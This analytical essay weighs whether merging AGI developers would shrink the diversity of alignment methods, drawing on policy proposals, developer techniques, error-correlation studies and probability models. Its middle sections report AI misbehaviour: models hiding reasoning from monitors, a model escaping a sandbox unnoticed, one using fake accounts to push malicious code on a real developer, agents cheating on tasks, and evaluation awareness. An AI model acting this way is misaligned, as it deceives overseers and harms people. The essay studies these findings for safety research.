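Hadshar and Davidson's strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems quickly and cheaply, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control.

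One way of doing so would be to give an AI a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve everyone. Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose this. They are also best placed to notice that a rival's alignment method has failed, so the objections about power and variety have more in common than they first seem to.

It could help to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and to have its charter forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold, because a monopoly could change its policy and stop sharing its best product without the risk of bankruptcy that can keep a company with competitors sharing.

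MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2026, reached the opposite conclusion, also tentatively. He thinks an international project is the most desirable feasible option, mainly because a monopoly on AGI would give breathing space. He agrees that regulated private companies would carry less risk of abuse of power. But he thinks an international project would carry less risk than a purely American one, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a coalition is less likely to abuse its power than a single country whose leader happens to be one of those few.

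They disagree partly because they have different projects in mind. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a single president applies less to a board of nine governments, though the American majority on MacAskill's board makes the difference smaller. The two sides also weigh the dangers differently. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and say a higher figure could change their verdict. Somebody who thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe will accept a good deal of concentrated power to prevent it, but should also want to know whether the one remaining project would choose an alignment method that works.

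### Shared ownership and inspection

Some plans are meant to achieve the same gains without a merger. In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, either one widely owned company or several could develop AGI, with stronger corporate governance and within a framework that governments support. He thinks this model could include more of the world than a national project, would give powerful parties a reason to cooperate, and could start soon because companies, shares and courts already exist.

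In the race model, shared ownership would work by lowering enmity. A pension fund with shares in all five leading developers loses little when one overtakes another. But the executives who decide how long to test a model may want to win for reasons unrelated to dividends, and a government with a 2% stake might still want its own AGI. The companies would remain separate, so the number of alignment bets need not change. However, investors who owned shares in all five might object to paying for five alignment programmes and press the companies to share one.

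Inspection would change ownership even less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, but it doesn't run their reactors. A similar agency for AI could check that developers kept to agreed limits on training. Hadshar and Davidson suggest something close to this for a world with several projects. Developers would need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model.

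A rule like that could create a pause even if no developer had a lead. Its weakness is that inspectors can count chips, roughly as they can weigh uranium, but they have no instrument for measuring whether a model is aligned, so they would find it easier to enforce a slowdown than a safety standard. Developers could keep their separate methods, but methods that produced evidence inspectors could easily read would have an advantage, even if other methods worked better.

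### Plan A

The most ambitious plan for keeping many developers is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. This nonprofit became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It published Plan A in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the plan's scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Each country could also destroy the other's computing power, as a deterrent to cheating.

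The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement, explains how the openness would work. Companies would do all frontier training and experiments in special research data centres monitored by the American and Chinese governments. Code, experiments and training methods would be open to anybody who asked. Model weights would stay locked away even from the researchers. Each centre would send out only about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything it sent would be public. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would therefore use the centre's entire allowance for nearly twelve days, and the public could see the transfer. Anyone could buy computing time in a centre and experiment on unfinished models.

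Sharing all research between companies is meant to take away the reward for racing. The supplement's example is "neuralese", AI reasoning in a form that people can't read. Many researchers would rather keep reasoning readable because it helps them spot bad behaviour, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does it first. If every company could see every experiment and copy every result, a company that gave up readable reasoning would keep its advantage for about a day. Ordinary inspection wouldn't achieve this, because companies would still keep secrets from one another and might try to persuade inspectors that neuralese was harmless.

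The race model gives a reason to worry about this, because when competitors know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Companies that copy one another have hardly any lead, and Plan A would produce dozens of nearly equal competitors who knew exactly how close they were. While the deal held, this wouldn't matter much, because governments would limit everyone's speed and rivals would see any corner-cutting. If the deal collapsed, conditions would be close to the worst in the model. An exclusive project with a long lead would have more time to recover from a broken agreement.

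### Objections to Plan A

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that open research might lead someone to publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The reader wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear weapons. The project's members replied that Plan A already tries hard to slow the discovery of new algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether systems were safe.

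They also doubt that secrecy would work well. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor send messages out. By that guess, the strictest secrecy would still greatly reduce leaks, so the reply depends on the limits keeping researchers from discovering the most dangerous algorithms.

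Critics have also complained that the plan doesn't say how countries would settle disputes over what to ban. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR quotes the project's own description, in which a country that dislikes somebody's research would raise it and "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". That is vague for an agreement between two governments that can each wreck the other's computing power. The project replies that it considered a more formal structure, would welcome a better one, and thinks even the loose version improves on the present.

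Another complaint is that monitoring equipment in every large data centre would let governments see a dangerous amount of what people do with AI. The project replies that governments can already force companies to do a great deal, and that openness would at least let citizens watch governments. Under its proposal, people could use AI for everyday tasks without anyone keeping records, but only with models some way behind the frontier.

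Cotra would like full openness. In an earlier risk study, METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish, and could not ask companies open-ended questions such as how they trained their models. But she calls full openness a very tall order, because companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The project accepts that a weaker form, with auditors and redacted reports, would still be compatible with Plan A. This would be easier to agree on, but would restore some of the incentive to take shortcuts in secret.

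### When everyone can copy everyone

Plan A could do more for the variety of alignment methods than any exclusive project. Dozens of companies with separate budgets would work at the frontier, so a researcher whose idea was rejected by one could take it to many others. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, only a small fraction of the people able to do alignment research have access to the latest models. Under full openness, an academic with an unfashionable method could test it on those models without joining a company.

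But copying would remove the reward for developing a good alignment method as well as the reward for taking a dangerous shortcut. Suppose one company spends three years on mathematical guarantees while another trains its model on a written statement of values. If the written statement gives good results sooner, the first company can adopt it immediately and save the remaining expense. If the guarantees turn out better, the second company can copy them for free. Neither gains much from having funded its own research, so both have a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Dozens of developers could all end up relying on whichever method looked good earliest. Governments could narrow the choice further, since they would decide which lines of research were worth the risk, and a mistaken ban would apply everywhere at once.

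Openness would also let thousands of outsiders look for flaws in the popular method. If somebody found one, companies could drop the method quickly, but they would need another to switch to. Universities and nonprofits might keep working on other methods for reasons other than profit, but they could rarely afford tests at frontier scale. Since Plan A would limit how much training each company could do, regulators could offer a larger allowance to developers that pursued a different method, and a competitor couldn't get that allowance by copying.

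## How different are today's alignment bets?

If the leading developers already use much the same alignment method, merging them into one project would end the race between them without losing many alternative methods.

Counting methods is harder than counting companies, because two techniques with different names may do the same thing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) cites the example of unlearning, which aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, and refusal training, which teaches the model not to share it. Researchers proposed unlearning as a second safeguard alongside refusal training. Later work found that the two function similarly, so a developer that used both would have had less protection than it thought.

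### What the three leading developers do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pretrain a large network and then shape its behaviour in post-training. They differ mainly in how they tell the model what good behaviour is and how they hope to notice if the training has failed.

Anthropic writes a constitution, a long description of the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. The underlying technique, which it published in 2022, has two stages. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of written principles, and Anthropic trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles at length, in the hope that Claude will behave well in situations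 that no rule covers. Anthropic has also invested heavily in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, reads more like a rulebook. For example, it sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business using the model and the person typing disagree. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The model first trains on examples of such reasoning, and then a second model that can see the rules scores its answers. OpenAI also relies on reading what its models write as they reason. In 2025 its researchers used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. They warned that punishing a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it.

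*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan, describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge answers they could not judge alone, for example by pointing out flaws in one another's arguments. The second is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does in case training has failed, much as a company would with an employee who might be a spy.

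Some of these differences could turn out to matter. A model that has learned the reasons for a rule might cope better with a new situation than one that has learned only the rule. But each company also does much of what the others emphasise. All three use reinforcement learning, get models to grade other models, study their networks' internal workings and monitor their systems in use.

### Approaches outside the leading companies

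LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. It could act as a check on other AI systems by estimating how likely their actions are to cause harm. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, set out to combine AI with mathematical proof, so that a system could act only if a checker had verified that its plan would stay within stated limits. Neither organisation has built a frontier model.

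Published research suggests that companies have left this sort of work largely to others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also identified three kinds of research on which the companies had published little or nothing and had no strong incentive to do more: safety by design (attempts to build systems that are safe from the start), deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, and the safety of many AI systems interacting.

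Several of the nine approaches may be layers of protection around the same model, so they don't amount to nine separate bets. The number of papers is also only a rough guide to spending, because a company can publish a great deal on a minor project and keep a major one secret. The count is now more than two years old, and Anthropic has since done work close to the second neglected category. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

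### What they have in common

Much of the similarity goes back to 2017. That year, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI from people's preferences between pairs of examples, and a lot of later alignment work is based on it. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, went on to co-found Anthropic. Jan Leike, another co-author, was then at DeepMind, later helped to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

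Researchers who move between companies take their ideas with them, which tends to make the companies more alike. These moves also give an unpopular idea a second chance at another company, which would not be possible with a single project.

The companies also share a safeguard. Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. In a 2025 paper, researchers from all three companies and elsewhere called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning behind them.

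AISI's tests indicate that this safeguard is getting weaker. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Newer models were also better at leaving specific things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

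AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly defended sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in each sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

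Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well GPT-6 Astra can be monitored. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. So a company that trains its model on a constitution and one that uses a rulebook could both miss that the training hadn't worked, if both relied on written reasoning to reveal it. This would be a shared failure, one that affects several approaches at once because they depend on the same assumption.

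凤凰网科技 notes that AISI explicitly told models to leave things out in its test, and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

An incident during AISI's own testing in July 2026 also involved a weakness that several developers share. AISI had asked an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports,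 for example, that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. This is some evidence that the models share a weakness, though it affects some much more than others.

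### Why cheating rates differ

Models from different developers can still behave very differently. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, including one of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

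These are some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
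| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's best and worst models in the table are about 55 percentage points apart, while its best model and OpenAI's are about seven apart, so the table is not a reliable ranking of alignment methods. Google may well have changed its methods between generations of models, but results may also depend on a model's size, the amount of post-training it receives and how carefully engineers close loopholes in its training tasks.

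Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. With no warning, all but one model cheated. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% without retraining, although four models cheated more when warned.

A low score might also mean that a model recognised it was being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, XenoSpectrum reports. A table of scores won't settle why a model behaved well.

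Models aligned by different methods can also get similar scores. Two methods might each let a model cheat in 4% of runs today, then fail in quite different ways on a much more capable system. The tracker measures how well each model behaves on these tasks, which is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't show how many different alignment bets developers are making.

Reinforcement learning is one cause of cheating that all the companies share. It rewards results, so it also rewards cheating that the grader misses. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

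### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity more directly by checking whether models give the same wrong answers. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. The paper also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions.

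Having different developers made only a modest difference. After allowing for accuracy and other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 2 points more often on the second. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 points higher on the first leaderboard and 14 points higher on the second.

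Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent, so simple agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

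A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would. The measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

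More recent tests suggest that adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. He calculated that the nine models were worth about two independent votes.

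Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, but Chen found a similar excess of joint failures in other tests.

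*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the reverse of what Kim and Goel found, though on far fewer questions. Claude and Gemini did best on its 62 tasks, and their errors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. But errors that look independent can have a common cause. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), AI-written programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying fault.

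All these studies measure errors on tasks, not failures of alignment methods. Two companies could use completely different alignment methods and still have models that miss the same mathematics problems, perhaps because both models learned from much the same text. Two models might also make different mistakes in mathematics but deceive their users for the same reason.

The results matter more for alignment when one model supervises another, because a developer that uses a model to grade answers in training, or to watch for misbehaviour, inherits that model's blind spots. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A developer that used a competitor's model as a monitor would therefore get a less independent check than it might expect.

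### What a merger would remove

On this evidence, the three leading developers are making versions of the same main bet, which is that they can train a network they don't fully understand to behave well, use other models to grade and monitor it, and notice in time if something has gone wrong. Interpretability could count as a second bet, because it might still work when models' written reasoning no longer reveals much, but all three companies study it. LawZero and ARIA are making more distinctive bets, but without the resources of a frontier developer.

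A merger of the three companies would therefore remove fewer than three separate methods. How much that matters depends on why alignment fails. If the companies' main bet rests on a false assumption, three versions of it offer little more protection than one. If success depends on details, such as how engineers reward a model or close loopholes in its tasks, the three versions could turn out quite differently. The range of cheating rates among Google's own models suggests that details matter a lot for the failures we can measure today. The decline in monitorability is a reason to worry that the shared assumption may not hold as models become more capable.

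A merger would also make it harder for the companies to diverge later. If written reasoning stopped being useful, three separate companies could each look for a different replacement, and one might find something the others had dismissed. After merging, the companies would also lose some of their value as critics of one another. OpenAI and Anthropic acted as such critics in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results.

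LawZero and ARIA could continue their work after a merger, but a ban on frontier training outside the project, like the one in MacAskill's plan, could stop them from testing whether their designs work at frontier scale.

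## How much is a second or a fifth bet worth?

If a merger reduced the variety of alignment methods, the loss would depend on how much a second or a fifth bet adds to the first. Nobody knows the real odds, so the numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

Suppose there are five approaches to alignment (n = 5), and each has a 30% chance of working on very capable AI (p = 0.3).

### Independent bets and shared failures

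If the approaches succeed or fail independently, each fails with probability 0.7, and all five fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

A second bet raises the chance of having a working method from 30% to 51%. The fifth raises it only from 76% to 83%, because one of the other four has probably worked already. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) uses the same formula to study research in general, and finds that funding more approaches is worthwhile when success would be worth more and when any single approach is less likely to work. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment.

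Independence is a generous assumption, though. Suppose there is a 50% chance (c = 0.5) that all five approaches fail together, perhaps because they all rely on people being able to read a model's reasoning. For each approach to keep its overall 30% chance, it must work with probability p/(1 − c), or 60%, when there is no shared failure. The chance that at least one works is then

(1 − c)[1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))^n] = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5) ≈ 49%

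However many approaches of this kind a project pays for, its chance of success can't rise above 50%. The second approach adds 12 percentage points, but the fifth adds less than one.

Investors who hope for at least one huge success have the same problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) models a fund with shares in 40 start-ups. If the start-ups' results are independent, raising each one's chance of huge success from 2% to 4% cuts the risk of having none from 44.5% to 19.6%. If the results are correlated, it cuts the risk only from 54.6% to 33.4%.

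When shared failure is likely, a method with a lower chance of working can be the better addition. Suppose a project already has the five approaches above and can add a sixth. Another of the same kind, with a 30% chance of working, would raise the project's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points. A method with only a 10% chance would raise it by 5 points if the shared failure didn't affect it, because it would work in a tenth of the 51% of cases in which the other five all fail. But a project with only one approach would gain more from the 30% method (12 points) than from the 10% one (7 points).

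Dung and Mai (2025) reach a similar view in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or an early tendency for models to fake good behaviour. The techniques that are cheapest to use on today's models, including training on ratings from people or from other models, shared almost all their weaknesses. Bengio's Scientist AI avoided most of them, but it would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies in a race have a strong reason not to pursue it. Dung and Mai suggest that a well-funded public project could afford to. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than experiments.

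Competition may even push companies towards similar bets. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, model two teams competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. If one team moves to a more unusual approach, it becomes more likely that one team will succeed where the other fails. Society benefits whoever wins, but each team cares only about its own wins, so both choose approaches that are too similar. In principle, the director of a joint project could do better by assigning teams to different approaches. But Scherer warns that a single organisation running several trials may favour the same broad approach in all of them.

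### Best shot and weakest link

So far, one working approach has been enough. That makes sense for research, because other developers can copy a method that works. But if five developers each deploy their own approach, and any failure is catastrophic, then all five approaches have to work. The chance of that is

p^n = 0.3^5 ≈ 0.2%

With the shared failure, it is (1 − c)(p/(1 − c))^n = 0.5 × 0.6^5, or about 4%.

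Economists have names for these two situations. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) calls a good "best-shot" if society gets the largest of the amounts that individuals provide, and "weakest-link" if it gets the smallest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with city walls. A city's defence is a best-shot good if it has several walls and only the highest matters, and a weakest-link good if it has one wall and attackers can climb over the lowest part.

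| Number of approaches | At least one works (independent) | At least one works (shared failure) | All work (independent) | All work (shared failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 0.2% | 4% |

Using more varied alignment approaches makes it more likely that at least one works, but less likely that all of them do. Variety therefore helps when one success is enough and hurts when every approach has to work.

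*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to AI. Unsafe development in any country could endanger everyone, which is a weakest-link problem. A single breakthrough in mathematical verification could help everyone, so the paper treats that as a best-shot problem and suggests concentrating resources on a few key technical challenges. That is good advice for choosing which problems to work on, but if nobody knows which approach to a problem will succeed, putting all the resources into one approach wastes the advantage of needing only one success.

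Hirshleifer also found that people are especially likely to contribute too little to best-shot goods. A country can save its money and hope that somebody else finds the answer. This is a reason for governments to share the cost of alignment research, whatever they decide about deployment.

In the example, the best arrangement is a joint project that tries all five approaches and deploys only one that works. It would produce a safe system 83% of the time, or 49% with the shared failure. A project with one method would succeed 30% of the time, and five separate developers 0.2% of the time, or 4% with the shared failure. The comparison is a little unfair to the separate developers, because it assumes that they deploy without knowing whether their methods work, while the joint project knows. If they also knew, and would all hold back an unsafe system, they would be just as safe. The race model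 gives reasons to doubt that they would hold back.

A sixth project could be useful or dangerous, depending on what it released. If its approach were independent of the other five, it would raise the chance that at least one works from 83% to 88%. But if the project also deployed its own frontier system, the chance that all the deployed systems were safe would fall from 0.2% to 0.07%. It could avoid this added risk by publishing its method and leaving deployment to others.

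### Telling good methods from bad

A project that tries five approaches and picks one at random has a 30% chance of picking one that works, the same as if it had tried only one. The other 53 points of the 83% come entirely from being able to tell good methods from bad.

Real tests are somewhere between perfect and useless. Suppose a test passes every sound method and catches a share d of the unsound ones, and the project deploys a method chosen at random from those that pass. If each method has probability p of being sound, it passes with probability p + (1 − p)(1 − d). With p at 30% and d at 60%, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. A method that passes is therefore sound with probability 0.3/0.58, or about 52%.

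If the approaches are independent, that 52% stays the same however many the project tries. Trying more raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that an approach that passes is sound.

| Unsound methods caught by the test | One method | Five independent methods | Five methods with shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% sound, 70% unsound | 30% sound, 70% unsound | 30% sound, 70% unsound |
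| 60% | 30% sound, 28% unsound | 51% sound, 48% unsound | 39% sound, 57% unsound |
| 95% | 30% sound, 3.5% unsound | 78% sound, 9% unsound | 48% sound, 13% unsound |
| 100% | 30% sound, 0% unsound | 83% sound, 0% unsound | 49% sound, 0% unsound |

The table gives the chances of deploying a sound or an unsound system. In the remaining cases, nothing passes, so the project deploys nothing. With the 60% test, going from one method to five independent ones makes a sound deployment much more likely, but it raises the chance of an unsound one by almost as much. When the methods share a failure, the chance of an unsound deployment grows far more than the chance of a sound one. A project with one method would have the same problem if it kept trying new things until something passed. A project therefore needs better tests as it tries more methods.

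Present tests fall well short of 95%, at least for faults that a model conceals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The 14 behaviours included flattery and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator then examined each model and had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might well do better.

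The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. For models that had learned from examples and then had the more effective training against confessing, the tool was hardly better than conversation. If some alignment methods leave faults that are harder to detect than others, a test comparing the methods may favour the one whose faults are hardest to detect.

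The choice is even harder because models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test.

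A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than it seems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But a project would need to catch a model that behaves well in a test for the wrong reasons, and such a model needn't say that it suspects a test.

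Choosing well is hard even when success is easy to measure. Scherer recounts that American officials initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and that the methods' ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. Poorer countries later came to prefer centrifuges. The engineers could at least measure how much material each process produced, whereas an alignment method may give no such clear result until the AI it is supposed to control is powerful enough to do serious harm.

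### Splitting the budget

The example also assumes that each of five teams would be as likely to succeed as a single team, which means giving them five times as much money, computing power and staff in total. A project with a fixed budget R would have to divide it among them.

Suppose a budget R is split equally among n teams, and each team succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−kR/n), where k measures how much progress a given amount of money buys. If the teams are independent, all n fail with probability exp(−kR/n)^n = exp(−kR), which doesn't depend on n. Splitting the budget therefore doesn't change the chance that at least one team succeeds. If one team with the whole budget has a 30% chance, five teams with a fifth each have about a 7% chance apiece and 30% between them.

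A fixed cost favours fewer teams. If each team must spend F before its research begins, perhaps on its own base model, n teams have R − nF left between them for research, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − exp(−k(R − nF)). When F is a tenth of the budget, that chance is 27% with one team and 16% with five.

Diminishing returns favour splitting the budget among more teams. If progress grows with the square root of a team's budget, all n teams fail with probability exp(−k√(R/n))^n = exp(−k√(nR)), which falls as n rises. If k is set so that a single team again has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds is 55%.

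Some approaches may also fail no matter how much money is spent on them. If each approach has a 30% chance of being sound in principle, even a project with unlimited money would fail 70% of the time with one approach, but only 17% of the time with five. The case for variety therefore gets stronger as a project gets richer, and a joint project would be very rich because it would have several countries' chips.

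Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to pursue parallel designs when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. Alignment meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how much teams can learn from small models. Teams could save money by sharing a base model, but any flaws in that model could then affect all of their work.

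A project with enough time can try approaches one after another. Scherer analyses an example that Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of revealing a design that is cheap and quick to finish. With one prototype, developing the aircraft costs an average of $90 million in total and takes 58 months. With two prototypes built at once, it costs $88 million and takes 51 months. Building up to three in turn, and stopping at the first good one, lowers the total to $80 million but takes 66 months.

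An exclusive project could make this trade more easily than competing companies could, because its main advantage is that it can slow down. Trying five methods in turn might give it as much variety as trying five at once, at a lower cost. But it would have to admit that its current method had failed and start on another before deploying anything.

### Changing the assumptions

Treating success as all or nothing is one of the example's less important simplifications. If success is a matter of degree, extra bets still bring diminishing returns, and they are still worth little when the methods are much alike. Suppose a method's reliability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The best of n independent methods then has an average reliability of n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one, 67% for two and 83% for five. If reliability is instead equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, the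 best of five averages only 53%.

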